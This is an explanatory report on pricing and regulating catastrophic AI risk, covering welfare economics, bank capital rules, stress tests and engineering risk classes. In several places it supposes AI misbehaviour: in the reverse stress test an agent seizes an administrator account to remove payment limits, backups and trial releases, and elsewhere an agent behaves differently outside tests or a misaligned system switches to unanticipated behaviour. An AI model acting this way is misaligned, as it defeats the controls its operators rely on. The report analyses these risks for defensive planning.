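The best amount of protection can be small even when the first unit is infinitely valuable. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that future consumption is zero, that it otherwise equals today's, and that η is 2. If people can store goods safely, the first stored unit is infinitely valuable, but the best amount to store is only about 0.6% of consumption, because storing anything raises worst-case consumption above zero. Conte and Kelly cite a proof by Larry Karp that with safe storage, society would never set aside more than half of its consumption.

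Millner replies that no such store exists for a global catastrophe, which might destroy the savings as well. Spending then has to make the catastrophe less likely. In Millner's climate model, the probability density of warming T falls as T^(-g) and consumption falls as T^(-γ), so total willingness to pay is finite only if

$$g > 1 + \gamma(\eta - 1)$$

With g and γ both at 2, η must be below 1.5. Policy helps if it raises g, which makes the tail thinner. A faster shutdown does this for harm that spreads between AI agents, but a larger emergency fund does not.

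The budget also has to cover more than one catastrophe. Weitzman lists biotechnology, nanotechnology, asteroids, pandemics, nuclear proliferation and "runaway computer systems" as rivals to climate change. An infinite price for each gives no way to choose between them. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that finite prices can mislead too if analysts assess each threat separately. For a project i that removes one catastrophe, let w_i be the share of consumption society would pay for it if it were the only project, and τ_i the share it costs. If η is 2, the best set of projects S is the one that maximises

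$$\left(1+\sum_{i \in S}\frac{w_i}{1-w_i}\right)\prod_{i \in S}(1-\tau_i)$$

The benefits add up, but the costs multiply, because each project takes a share of the consumption left after the others. Suppose there are five threats, and society would pay 25% of its consumption to remove any one of them, while removing each costs 15%. Each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own. Yet the best choice is to remove only three, which is worth as much as a 23% rise in consumption, compared with 18% for removing all five. An AI safety programme can therefore be worth its cost on its own and still be rejected in favour of pandemic preparedness, or the other way round.

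### One release decision under different rules

Suppose a developer has a model that would permanently raise everyone's consumption by 10% if all goes well. It might also cause a catastrophe that ends civilisation. Some experts put the chance of catastrophe at one in a hundred and others at one in a billion, and no test can settle the disagreement.

With bounded utility, the developer can calculate how large a risk the benefit would justify. In Weitzman's version with η at 2, the break-even probability is about 0.09 divided by λ, which is one in 1,100 if λ is 100, one in 11,000 if λ is 1,000, and one in 110,000 if λ is 10,000. Under all three values, the developer should hold the model back if the probability is one in a hundred and release it if the probability is one in a billion. The developer still has to estimate the probability, but the calculation narrows the dispute, because experts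 who put it at one in a million would make the same decision as those who put it at one in a billion.

In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), Nassim Taleb, Rupert Read and colleagues reject this kind of weighing for activities that could cause ruin, meaning total and irreversible loss, if the harm could spread through the whole system. They would forbid such an activity until its proponents show that it is safe. Their main argument is that even a small risk of ruin accumulates with repetition. If each release carries a 0.1% chance of ruin, the chance of surviving a thousand releases is only 37%, and with enough releases ruin is almost certain. No benefit from one release can make up for ruin, because ruin also ends all later benefits.

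The rule in "The Precautionary Principle" (Taleb et al., 2014) applies only to harm that can spread. It covers genetically modified crops but not nuclear power stations, whose accidents the paper treats as local. The rule would allow the release of a model whose worst failure would bankrupt its developer, but not one that could help somebody make a contagious pathogen. To release the second model, the developer would have to prove that the danger was absent, which no number of clean tests can do.

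The repetition argument assumes that the risk per release does not fall. If it started at 1% and halved each time, the total risk over any number of releases would stay below 2%. Withholding a model also does little good if a competitor releases a similar one. A more basic difficulty is deciding which routes to ruin are plausible enough to count, because people can imagine one for almost any general-purpose technology. Weitzman called his theorem a "generalized precautionary principle" and worried that, taken literally, it would freeze all progress.

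Maximin is the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case. It needs no probabilities, but it ignores them even when they are available, along with every outcome except the worst, so a person who followed it strictly would never cross a road. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, considers it a terrible general rule for regulation. He defends it only in limited conditions, chiefly where the worst case is catastrophic and regulators cannot assign probabilities. Even then, he has doubts if avoiding the worst case means giving up very large gains. Both the conditions and the doubts apply to the release decision.

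The last approach, which RAND recommends in its work on deep uncertainty, is to look for an option that does tolerably well under many different models of the world. The table applies this approach to the release decision, using invented figures for the percentage change in living standards. Under "staged access", the developer runs the model on its own computers, admits users gradually and can withdraw the model.

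| Option | The model is harmless | Misuse builds up slowly | A pandemic strikes that the model could help fight | A sudden catastrophe follows any release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the model for download | +10 | −50 | −5 | −90 |
| Staged access | +7 | −3 | −10 | −90 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | −30 | 0 |

Without the last column, which represents a catastrophe too sudden to stop, staged access is never more than five points behind the best option, while publishing can be 50 points behind and holding back 25. Maximin also favours staged access, because its worst result is −10. With the last column included, both rules favour holding back. Since the rules agree in both cases, the choice between staged access and holding back depends on whether such a catastrophe belongs on the list.

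Staged access is attractive only because the developer can reverse it. Weitzman rejected the strategy of waiting and correcting course on climate change because carbon dioxide stays in the air so long. In one set of projections he cites, about 70% of the excess would remain a century after all emissions stopped. Conte and Kelly describe later models in which people learn fast enough to correct course anyway. A developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours, but it cannot recall copies people have downloaded or a pathogen somebody made with the model's help.

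### The risks of delay

Holding back a model also causes harm, including deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If the model would cut that number by 10%, delaying it by a year would result in six million more deaths. The delay would save as many people now alive, in expectation, if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 0.07 percentage points. Counting future generations makes the required reduction much smaller.

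Delaying a model's release can also have a heavy tail of losses. A capable model might help prevent a pandemic or a war, so a world without it remains exposed to those catastrophes for longer. A strict precautionary rule could then forbid both release and delay. Under maximin, the choice depends on which of two barely imaginable worst cases someone judges worse.

The benefits of releasing a model might be heavy-tailed too. Sunstein warns that regulation can block "miracles", improbable but enormous gains that mirror the worst cases. If the possible gains and losses both have infinite means, the expected value of a release is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined and so gives no reason either to release the model or to hold it back.

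This weakens an argument Weitzman uses for climate policy. He argues that if a policymaker thinks a heavy-tailed model and a thin-tailed model are equally likely to be right, policy should lean towards the heavy-tailed one, because wrongly ignoring it would be much worse than wrongly ignoring the other. Homeowners buy fire insurance for the same reason. The argument works when the extreme outcomes are mostly on one side, but for AI there are plausible extreme outcomes on both sides.

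The two sides are still not symmetrical if extra consumption matters less to people as they get richer. With η above 1, even infinite wealth has a finite value, so enormous economic gains cannot outweigh every risk. Longer lives are different, because an extra year can be worth as much as the one before. The amount of risk that AI's benefits could justify therefore depends on whether those benefits are greater wealth or longer lives.

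### Economic models of AI catastrophe

In the simplest model in *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024), AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction in each year of use. Society can stop using AI at any time, which ends both the growth and the risk but keeps the gains so far. Jones assumes that a year of life is now worth six times a year's consumption, in line with American estimates of the value of life. The best time to stop is when that ratio reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which here is 10.

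| Risk aversion η | Years of AI use | Final consumption, relative to today | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

The first row shows how much the utility function matters. With η at 1, the value of wealth has no upper limit, and society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. With η at 2, society stops using AI after less than five years. Even unlimited consumption would then justify a one-off extinction risk of at most 14%, or 8% with η at 3. If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, society would not use AI at all under any of the three values, because it should stop once the ratio reaches 5, and the ratio is already 6.

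Jones finds that people would accept much larger risks if AI also lengthened their lives. In the extreme case where AI doubled everyone's remaining years, and later years counted as much as earlier ones, any extinction risk below 50% would be worth taking. Jones counts only people now alive. The results also require an estimate of the yearly risk and do not help to produce one.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones calculates that if Americans value a life at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each of them, which is more than the country's yearly output per person. Spread over 20 years, that would justify spending at least 5% of output a year. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of output in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. The calculation assumes that spending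 can remove the risk. If spending removed only a tenth of the risk, the justified amount would also fall to a tenth.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, look at how fast to adopt a technology whose dangers society is still learning about. It may or may not be capable of causing a disaster. If a disaster occurs, some of the sectors that have adopted the technology will be unable to give it up. Society grows more confident as time passes without one. If μ is the initial probability that the technology is dangerous, and a dangerous technology causes disasters at a rate r per year, the probability after t quiet years is

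$$\mu_t = \frac{\mu e^{-rt}}{1-\mu+\mu e^{-rt}}$$

The best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, starting in sectors where a disaster would do less damage. If the damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because more is at stake while society is still learning. Unregulated firms adopt it too quickly because they do not bear all the damage. A uniform tax reduces this problem but generally does not eliminate it, because the danger differs between sectors.

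How much we learn during a delay depends on r, the rate at which a dangerous technology causes disasters, and simply waiting provides almost no information about the rarest catastrophes. If the initial probability that the technology is dangerous is 10%, and a dangerous technology causes a disaster about once in five years, ten years without a disaster reduce that probability to 1.5%. If a dangerous technology causes a disaster about once in a hundred years, the same ten years reduce it only to 9.1%.

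## Stress tests and capital rules borrowed from finance

Bank regulators have long had to prepare for losses too rare to learn about from experience. A bank with ten years of records may have to hold capital against a loss expected once in a thousand years. Regulators first used statistical measures of tail risk, dropped some that worked badly, and now also require banks to work through hypothetical disasters. AI developers and their customers could borrow these methods and learn from the ones that failed.

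### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Value at risk and expected shortfall each sum up the tail in one number. Choose a small probability p, and let X be the loss over some period. The value at risk is the loss that X exceeds with probability p (or, if no loss fits exactly, the smallest one that X exceeds with probability at most p). The expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst share p of cases:

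$$P(X > \mathrm{VaR}_p) = p, \qquad \mathrm{ES}_p = \frac{1}{p}\int_0^p \mathrm{VaR}_u\,du$$

Suppose a bank uses an AI service that has a 0.8% chance per year of causing a $100 million loss. At the 1% level, the value at risk is zero, and it would still be zero if the loss were $100 billion. If the bank adds a second, independent service with the same risk, the chance of at least one loss rises to 1.6%, and the value at risk rises to $100 million. A manager who checked the value at risk of each service separately would have seen no risk in either. The expected shortfall is $80 million for each service and about $101 million for the two together, so it shows the risk even when each service is checked separately.

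For a Pareto tail, the two measures have a simple relationship. Incidents that cost more than some level v follow a Pareto law of their own, which starts at v and has the same tail index a. Their average cost is therefore

$$\mathrm{ES}_p = \frac{a}{a-1}\,\mathrm{VaR}_p \quad \text{for } a > 1$$

The table applies this to the firm whose AI agents cause incidents of $1 million or more, at the loss level that one incident in a thousand exceeds.

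| Tail index a | Value at risk | Expected shortfall | Share of the shortfall from incidents rarer than one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | $16 million | $26 million | 2% |
| 1.5 | $100 million | $300 million | 10% |
| 1.1 | $534 million | $5.9 billion | 53% |
| 0.8 | $5.6 billion | infinite | – |

With a tail index of 1.1, a firm that held $534 million would have enough for 999 incidents in a thousand, but the remaining one would cost eleven times that on average. The value at risk is the $534 million, and it doesn't measure the size of losses above that amount.

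The weakness of expected shortfall is that the firm can hardly measure it. A record of 10,000 incidents contains about ten above the chosen level. If the index is 1.1, the average of those ten will usually be well below the true $5.9 billion, because more than half of that figure comes from incidents that the firm has probably never had. If the index is 0.8, expected shortfall depends on the largest possible loss. If the firm counts any loss above a cap as equal to the cap, expected shortfall is $9 billion with a cap of $10 billion, $57 billion with a cap of $1 trillion, and $177 billion with a cap of $100 trillion, while the value at risk stays the same.

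### What bank regulators changed

The Basel Committee decided in 2016 to replace value at risk with expected shortfall for market risk, the risk that the prices of assets a bank trades will move against it. The 2008 financial crisis had exposed the main defect of value at risk. A bank could hold positions that almost always made a little money but occasionally lost a fortune, and its required capital would barely reflect those rare losses.

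The old rule used value at risk, the loss that a bank would exceed 1% of the time, and the new one uses the average of the worst 2.5% of cases. If losses follow a normal distribution, the two are almost identical, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations. With a Pareto tail, the new figure is about 10% higher for a tail index of 3, 63% higher for an index of 1.5, and nearly five times as high for an index of 1.1. The change therefore mostly affects banks with heavy-tailed positions. Regulators still check the banks' models by counting the days on which losses exceed the value at risk, because this takes far less data than checking an average of extreme losses. The rules for loans still use the 99.9% value at risk.

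Operational losses, such as those from fraud and system failures, are closer to what an AI developer faces, and the committee stopped using internal models for them altogether. Under the earlier rules, a bank could use its own model to estimate the operational loss it would exceed in only one year out of a thousand. Suppose two banks each have ten losses a year of $1 million or more, and their analysts estimate tail indices of 0.8 and 1.2, both within the range that Chen and Wang collected for such losses. The first bank's model gives about $100 billion and the second's about $2.2 billion. If each index is estimated from a few dozen large losses, chance alone could easily produce the difference between them.

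Banks also chose different thresholds, curves and ways of adding expert opinion, so similar banks reported very different risks. The committee objected that the models were complex and their results hard to compare, and in 2017 it replaced them with a standard formula. The formula multiplies a measure of the bank's income by 12% to 18%, depending on size, and can adjust the result for the bank's average losses over ten years. The European Union leaves out the adjustment.

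A regulator could write a similar rule for AI, with a reserve that grows with the money agents control or the number of tasks they carry out. Firms could not shrink the reserve by choosing a loss distribution that understates the risk. But the formula would not estimate the tail, and the regulator would have to set the percentage without the decades of loss data that banks provided for the Basel figures.

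### Scenario stress tests

A stress test starts from a specified disaster, so nobody has to estimate the probability of extreme losses. The regulator sets out what happens to output, unemployment, interest rates and property prices over several years. Each bank works out what it would lose on its loans and investments, and the regulator compares the remaining capital with a minimum. A bank that falls short has to raise money or cut its risks. Lyon (2026), in *Bank of England reveals Armageddon-style scenario for stress test*, describes one such scenario, in which world trade fractures, inflation soars and British output collapses.

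A regulator could run a similar stress test on an AI developer. In the test scenario, the developer's most popular model corrupts customers' records for ten days before anyone notices, and 3,000 businesses then demand compensation. The developer would have to work out how long it would need to trace the damage, how much it would owe and whether it could pay. It might discover in the process that it has no list of affected customers.

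By the usual standard, a stress-test scenario should be "severe but plausible". Making a scenario severe is easy, but calling it plausible is a judgement about probability, even if nobody puts a number on it. Regulators can compare a recession scenario with 2008 or the 1930s, but they have no such record for an AI catastrophe, so experts who disagree about its probability will also disagree about whether it belongs in a stress test.

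### System-wide exercises

Firms that each pass a stress test alone can still fail together. Suppose ten banks check payments for fraud with a model from one provider, and each plans to switch to a second provider if the first one fails. In its own stress test, each bank assumes the switch works. But the second provider has spare capacity for only four of them, so the other six could not process payments safely.

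To find such problems, a regulator collects every firm's planned response to the same scenario, works out their combined effect, and can then give the firms a revised scenario that includes it. In financial markets, the usual problem is that firms all plan to sell the same assets or borrow from the same lenders. The Bank of England calls its version the system-wide exploratory scenario. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI’s Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) describes the current exercise, which is Britain's second and should finish in 2027. It covers private markets, where companies raise money outside public exchanges, and traces how a deep global recession would spread through asset managers, investors and banks to the supply of credit. The scenario already includes a fall in the value of AI companies and a setback to AI development.

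Stress tests for AI would be most useful against accumulation risk, because they would force firms to disclose at least some of the model providers their agents depend on.

### A reverse stress test for the AI-agent firm

A reverse stress test assumes that an organisation has failed and works back to the events that could have caused the failure. British regulators have required banks to run such tests since 2010. The method suits AI because it is usually much easier to establish how large a loss would make a firm fail than how large the worst possible accident could be.

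Suppose again that the AI-agent firm has $500 million of its own money and defines failure as losing all of it in one event. Its staff then look for ways this could happen.

They find three routes to a $500 million loss, which would make the firm fail. Agents can approve payments of up to $5 million each, with no overall limit, so a hundred payments to fake suppliers would reach that total. Agents can also damage the order and accounting systems, and each day without those systems costs $10 million, so the firm would fail after 50 days. Finally, agents write software that 2,000 customers use, and a fault could cost each customer $250,000. The table lists an action for each route and the most the firm could lose by that route once the action is taken.

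| Route to failure | Action | Largest remaining loss |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to fake suppliers | The firm's bank enforces a limit of $25 million a day for all agents together, and staff check every payment within four days | $100 million |
| Damage to the firm's own systems | Staff keep offline copies and practise rebuilding everything within 12 days | $120 million |
| Faulty software sent to customers | Each new version goes to 100 customers for a trial period before the rest receive it | $25 million |

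The next step is to look for shared causes. All the agents run on the same model, so one bad update could set off all three routes at once, for a total loss of $245 million, which the firm could survive. But suppose the staff discover that a single administrator account can raise the payment limit, erase the copies and skip the trial period. Anyone who took over that account, including one of the firm's own agents, could remove all three protections and expose the firm to the original losses again. The firm should therefore divide those powers between different people, keep the copies where no online account can reach them, and give someone outside the software team a way to stop every agent.

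None of this required a tail index or a probability. The firm would need a rough idea of likelihood only for expensive actions, because it could not afford to block every conceivable route. Some of the protection also covers causes that nobody listed. The bank's payment limit works the same way whether the payments come from a criminal, a faulty update or something entirely new.

The exercise covers only the failure the firm has chosen, so it leaves out losses that fall on outsiders. A government would have to start from a different failure, such as a month without electricity or more patients than hospitals could treat, and the routes to that failure would involve many firms the government does not control.

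### Financial regulators' AI exercises

Regulators now apply these methods to AI, mainly because of cyberattacks. Yong (2026) writes in *When machines attack*, a BIS paper, that frontier models can find serious weaknesses in software, write code to exploit them and carry out attacks with many steps, so attackers need less skill and time. The same abilities help defenders find and fix weaknesses sooner. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) adds that shared technologies and providers are tying financial firms more closely together, and that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control AI agents, whether they act alone or in groups.

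Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international watchdog, wrote to the G20 governments in August. Martin (2026) reports in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* that Bailey urged financial institutions and technology companies to prepare for disruption that hits several firms at once, or technology they share.

AI is one option for the Bank of England's next system-wide exploratory scenario, but as of October the Bank had not decided, according to Claims Journal's sources. Officials worry about cyberattacks, a collapse in AI share prices, and AI trading agents responding to a shock in similar ways and making it worse. Separately, Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank will include frontier AI in its 2027 cyber and operational resilience stress test. That test examines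 how firms and the wider sector would respond to disruption and restore services.

Smaller exercises come first. In October 2026, an industry group simulated the failure of a global cloud provider, and in December the authorities plan to practise coordinating their response to several simultaneous AI incidents. The Bank is also updating the security tests in which specialists imitate real attackers. In a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 88% of responding firms expected the cyber abilities of frontier AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years.

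The G7 countries are moving in the same direction, though their plans are vaguer. On 16 October, Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, announced that the group would hold tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through a simulated crisis. Colliander (2026), in *AI-attacker mot banker ökar*, relays a Reuters report that ministers had approved the idea, that the authorities would use the results to revise their crisis manuals, and that private banks might take part in some scenarios. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *G7*, an Italian agency report, quotes an official communiqué that mentions only discussing the risks and ways to strengthen preparedness. According to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026), the G7's cyber experts had already simulated a large cross-border attack in May, and officials had set no date for the new exercises when they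 announced them.

Such drills have many weaknesses to find. Colliander reports that when Sweden's financial regulator surveyed 50 financial firms in the spring, it found gaps in their continuity, crisis and recovery plans. In South Korea, attackers who reportedly used advanced AI tools exposed the personal data of at least 140,000 people in a wave of attacks on large banks. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, has told banks that they can no longer assume their defences will hold, and the Bank is working with them on plans to recover from severe damage.

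These are sensible responses to an existing threat. They focus on problems financial regulators already know, namely attacks on banks, outages and market panics. They will provide useful evidence about how quickly payments could resume, but very little about harms that begin outside the financial system, such as an AI-assisted pandemic.

### Dark speculation

Every stress test needs a scenario, and regulators usually write these occasionally and by committee. Carpenter and colleagues propose making scenario writing a permanent activity, which they call dark speculation, to describe catastrophes that no one has yet imagined.

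A public or private agency writes a detailed account of one catastrophe. Underwriters, who estimate risks for insurers, then assign it a yearly probability and a cost. The agency adds their figures to a running estimate of total risk, publishes the result and starts on the next scenario. The underwriters also learn from real accidents.

Each account has to describe a chain of events with at least one point where a different action would have prevented the loss. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist uses an AI model to choose a nerve agent, makes it in a laboratory and contaminates twenty New York subway cars. Security agencies could break that chain by watching for such requests to the model and then checking laboratories for the ingredients. Officials can therefore use the scenario to plan prevention as well as to estimate losses.

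The mathematical model compares this process with an analyst who does not speculate systematically. Let λ_k be the yearly rate of imagined catastrophe k, ξ_k its average cost, and π_k the chance that the analyst happens to think of it anyway. Relative to the speculators' estimate, the analyst's error in expected yearly losses is

$$\sum_k (\pi_k - 1)\,\lambda_k\,\xi_k$$

An analyst who might miss some kinds of harm will, on average, underestimate expected losses. Suppose known kinds of AI accident cost an average of $100 million a year, and there are also five speculative catastrophes, each with a one in a thousand chance per year and a cost of $20 billion. Those five add $100 million to the expected annual loss, for a total of $200 million. If the analyst has a 40% chance of thinking of each one, the estimate will average $140 million. The gap is widest in the early rounds, before the analyst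 has had time to learn.

The result follows almost directly from the assumptions. The benchmark is the speculators' own estimate, so the model shows that they count more catastrophes, but not that their total is closer to the truth. Showing that would require the underwriters' estimates to be about right on average. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the estimated costs, but assume that these average out to zero. This is doubtful with heavy tails, because people tend to be wrong by a factor, such as ten times too high or too low. If a catastrophe would cost $10 billion, and half the underwriters say $1 billion and half say $100 billion, their average is $50.5 billion, about five times the true cost.

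The average costs must also be finite, because a single catastrophe with an infinite average cost would make the total infinite regardless of the others. The agency could still add up each scenario's yearly chance of exceeding a fixed loss, such as $10 billion. For the five scenarios above, the sum would be about one in 200.

Separating the people who write the stories from the underwriters is meant to guard against exaggerated fears. A single frightening story could push the estimated risk past the point at which a regulator would ban a technology. Underwriters who did not write the story can treat it sceptically and give it a very low probability. The paper shows that this works if their probabilities fall fast enough as the stories become more extreme, but it gives no evidence that real underwriters behave this way.

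A more detailed scenario is easier to cost but less likely to happen exactly as written. In the US terrorism-insurance exercise, a car bomb goes off in Atlanta at 11:00 on Tuesday 19 September 2023, and the chance of that exact event was practically zero. An underwriter has to estimate the chance of a wider class of similar attacks instead, and adding the estimates for overlapping classes counts some attacks twice.

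That exercise, known as a data call, is the best precedent for the proposal. Insurers estimate property damage, lost business and workers' compensation claims, which shows that a government can make companies estimate the losses from an imagined attack. However, insurers did not have to estimate the probability of the Atlanta scenario, so it is much weaker evidence that anyone can do that. The damage was also limited to one city, whereas some of the AI catastrophes people fear would spread.

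Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge other gaps. They assume that catastrophes arrive independently, although one new method of attack could set off several. Scenario writers tend to imagine disasters similar to those they already know. Criminals could learn from published scenarios, and a misaligned AI system might switch to behaviour that people haven't prepared for, so the agency would have to keep some scenarios secret. Fewer people could then check the work.

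### Does the scenario become a ceiling?

A firm that passes a stress test may conclude that it is safe against anything. In July 2010, Ireland's two largest banks passed a Europe-wide stress test. Four months later, the Irish government needed an international rescue, largely because of losses at its banks. Actual losses could still exceed those in a harsher test scenario, which is the Lucretius problem again, with an imagined disaster in place of the worst one on record.

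The usual reply is that a stress test measures resilience and does not forecast anything. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisor of banks and insurers, relied on this argument after running its first live stress test in May 2026. *UK Insurers Urge Bank of England to Rethink ‘Dynamic’ Stress Test* (Seers and Tinson, 2026) describes how insurers with 80% of the British general insurance market faced a simulated earthquake on the US West Coast, a hurricane in the Gulf of Mexico, a British windstorm, European floods and a cyber incident within three weeks. They learned the details only as the exercise unfolded, and some had to cancel staff leave and bring in experts at short notice.

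A trade body objected that so many disasters in such a short time were very unlikely, and doubted that regulators could draw many policy conclusions from the test. The regulator answered that it wanted to see how the sector responds to a series of shocks. The regulator is right on this point, because even an unlikely combination can reveal that only one person in a firm knows how to run a particular model. The insurers' complaint about the burden is harder to dismiss, because if a scenario's probability doesn't matter, there is no obvious point at which a test becomes too severe to be worth the work.

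How well the reply works also depends on how the regulator uses the results. If the loss in the scenario sets the amount of capital a firm must hold, the scenario is a ceiling in practice. The objection is weaker when the test measures something that would help in many disasters, such as how fast staff can rebuild their systems.

Testers can also make the scenario worse until the firm fails, and report the point where that happens. Suppose a drill shows that the AI-agent firm needs six hours to stop all its agents. Harm that starts at $1 million exceeds the firm's $500 million after nine doublings, so the firm would fail if the harm doubled every 40 minutes or faster. If the firm could stop the agents within an hour, it could survive any harm that took longer than about seven minutes to double. These limits don't depend on how likely such an outbreak is, and they give the firm a target to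 improve. The drill provides no evidence about whether a real outbreak could spread too fast for the firm to survive.

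## Risk classes in engineering, national risk registers and AI law

Engineers and governments cannot run a drill for every possible accident, so they sort risks into classes and attach a rule to each class, such as accepting the risk, reducing it or forbidding the activity. Lawmakers and AI developers have begun to do the same. The worst class usually has no upper limit, so a lot depends on how they handle the risks in it.

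### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), the public version of a classified assessment, places 95 risks on one. Its companion volume, *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), sets out five likelihood bands, from below 0.2% to above 25%, and five levels of impact, from minor to catastrophic. A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen has a likelihood of 5–25% and the highest impact score.

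A national power failure gets the same impact score as that pandemic, in which up to half the population might fall ill. A disaster ten times worse would also get that score, because the scale has only five levels. The lowest likelihood band is open-ended too. For accidents and natural hazards, it covers anything with less than a 0.2% chance of happening in the next five years, or about one in 2,500 a year. An event expected once in 3,000 years therefore falls in the same band as one expected once in a billion years.

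Some organisations rank risks by multiplying their impact and likelihood scores, which can put the risks in the wrong order. Suppose each step up in impact means ten times more harm. A catastrophic event with a 0.1% chance scores 5 × 1 = 5, and a moderate event with a 0.5% chance scores 3 × 2 = 6. The first has 20 times the expected harm of the second but ranks below it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) warns that numerical risk scores can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision, especially when people use them to compare different kinds of risk.

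A matrix is still a quick way to see which of 95 risks need attention first, but it is poorly suited to deciding how much to spend on the risks in the catastrophic column.

### Safety integrity levels

Safety integrity levels rate the reliability of a protective system, not the severity of the accident it guards against. They come from IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, and run from 1 to 4. A system that acts only when needed may fail between one time in 10 and one in 100 at level 1, and between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 at level 4.

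Suppose the pressure in a chemical tank rises dangerously once every ten years, and the owner will accept a burst tank no more than once in 20,000 years. The automatic shutdown may then fail at most once in 2,000 demands, so it must meet level 3. If a burst would kill more people, the owner would accept one less often and need a higher level.

The standard has no level 5, and nobody may claim a failure rate below one in 100,000 demands for a single system. If the plant needs a lower rate, its designers have to add a separate barrier or remove the hazard, for example by storing less of the chemical. This is a better way to treat the top class than claiming a lower rate that nobody could verify.

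Separate barriers help only if they fail independently. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that in US aviation, a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not occur more than once in a billion flight-hours. Showing this through flight tests would take about three billion hours without such a failure, so engineers calculate the rate from the failure rates of individual systems. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But if a single cause disables both once in a million hours, they fail together a thousand times more often than the limit allows. An AI agent and an AI monitor that run on the same model could easily share such a cause.

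About 6,000 tests without a failure would be enough to show that an operator's command to stop its AI agents meets the one-in-2,000 target. The result would apply to ordinary faults, but not to an attacker who disables the command first or an agent that behaves differently outside tests. The operator would also need to know how often it will have to use the command and how often it can accept an accident, and neither number is available for an AI catastrophe.

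### Curves of frequency against deaths

An F–N curve replaces the boxes of a risk matrix with a line. For each number of deaths N, it shows the frequency F of accidents that kill at least N people. Both axes are logarithmic, so a power law appears as a straight line whose steepness is the tail index.

In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission released a well-known set of such curves in the Reactor Safety Study, also called the Rasmussen Report after its director, Norman Rasmussen. *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island* (Wood, 1981) reproduces the study's estimates of deaths soon after an accident.

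| Chance per reactor per year | Early deaths |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 110 or more |
| 1 in 100 million | 900 or more |
| 1 in a billion | 3,300 or more |

For a country with 100 reactors, each chance in the table is 100 times as high. An accident with at least 110 early deaths should then occur about once in 100,000 years, and one with at least 3,300 about once in ten million years. The study's tail gets thinner as the accidents get worse. Between the first two rows, accidents become ten times rarer and about eight times deadlier, for a tail index of 1.1. Between the last two, they become ten times rarer but less than four times deadlier, for an index of about 1.8.

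The curve's position depends on which deaths are counted. In the study's estimates, the one-in-10-million accident also causes 13,800 later deaths from cancer, more than a hundred times the number of early deaths.

Regulators draw a limit on the same graph and require the curve to stay below it, but they disagree about where the limit should be. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from once in a million years to once in 100 billion years. One such accident in ten million years would be acceptable under a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, but it is a hundred times the frequency that a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels treats as unacceptable. Some of the gap may come from applying the limits to different activities, but there is no single industrial standard that a regulator could copy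 for AI.

Limits on how often a disaster may happen become extremely low when extended to the largest disasters. If 1,000 deaths are acceptable once in a million years, and the acceptable frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, then the death of all eight billion people is acceptable once in eight trillion years. Neither an AI developer nor a regulator could show whether the developer met this limit.

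### As low as reasonably practicable

Many regulators set two limits on risk. In the British nuclear industry, the yearly risk of death that a plant poses to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. Between those limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding safeguards until the cost of the next one is "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. The rule developed from a British workplace safety law of 1974.

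Suppose a factory has a one-in-10,000 chance per year of an accident that would kill 100 people, and a new barrier would cut the chance to one in 100,000. The barrier would save 0.009 lives a year on average. At $10 million a life, that is worth $90,000 a year. If the regulator treats a cost above three times the benefit as grossly disproportionate, the factory has to install the barrier unless it costs more than $270,000 a year.

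Critics quoted by Koessler and colleagues call the rule vague and say it can make firms too cautious. It also depends on a safeguard's benefit, which nobody can calculate when losses are heavy-tailed. For the firm whose AI agents cause incidents with a tail index of 0.8, preventing one incident a year is worth $21 million if no loss can exceed $10 billion, and $155 million if losses can reach $100 trillion. With the same factor of three, the firm would have to spend up to $63 million or $465 million, respectively. A safeguard that costs $100 million a year would therefore be compulsory only under the higher cap.

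This calculation is unnecessary for risks above the upper limit, because they are unacceptable whatever the cost of reducing them. But somebody still has to estimate the probability well enough to tell whether a risk is above the limit.

### Fukushima and the design basis

Nuclear engineers also work from a list, called the design basis, of accidents that a plant must withstand, such as a broken cooling pipe or an earthquake of a stated strength. Designers have to show that the safety systems would cope with every accident on the list, even if one component failed at the same time. Anything worse is beyond the design basis.

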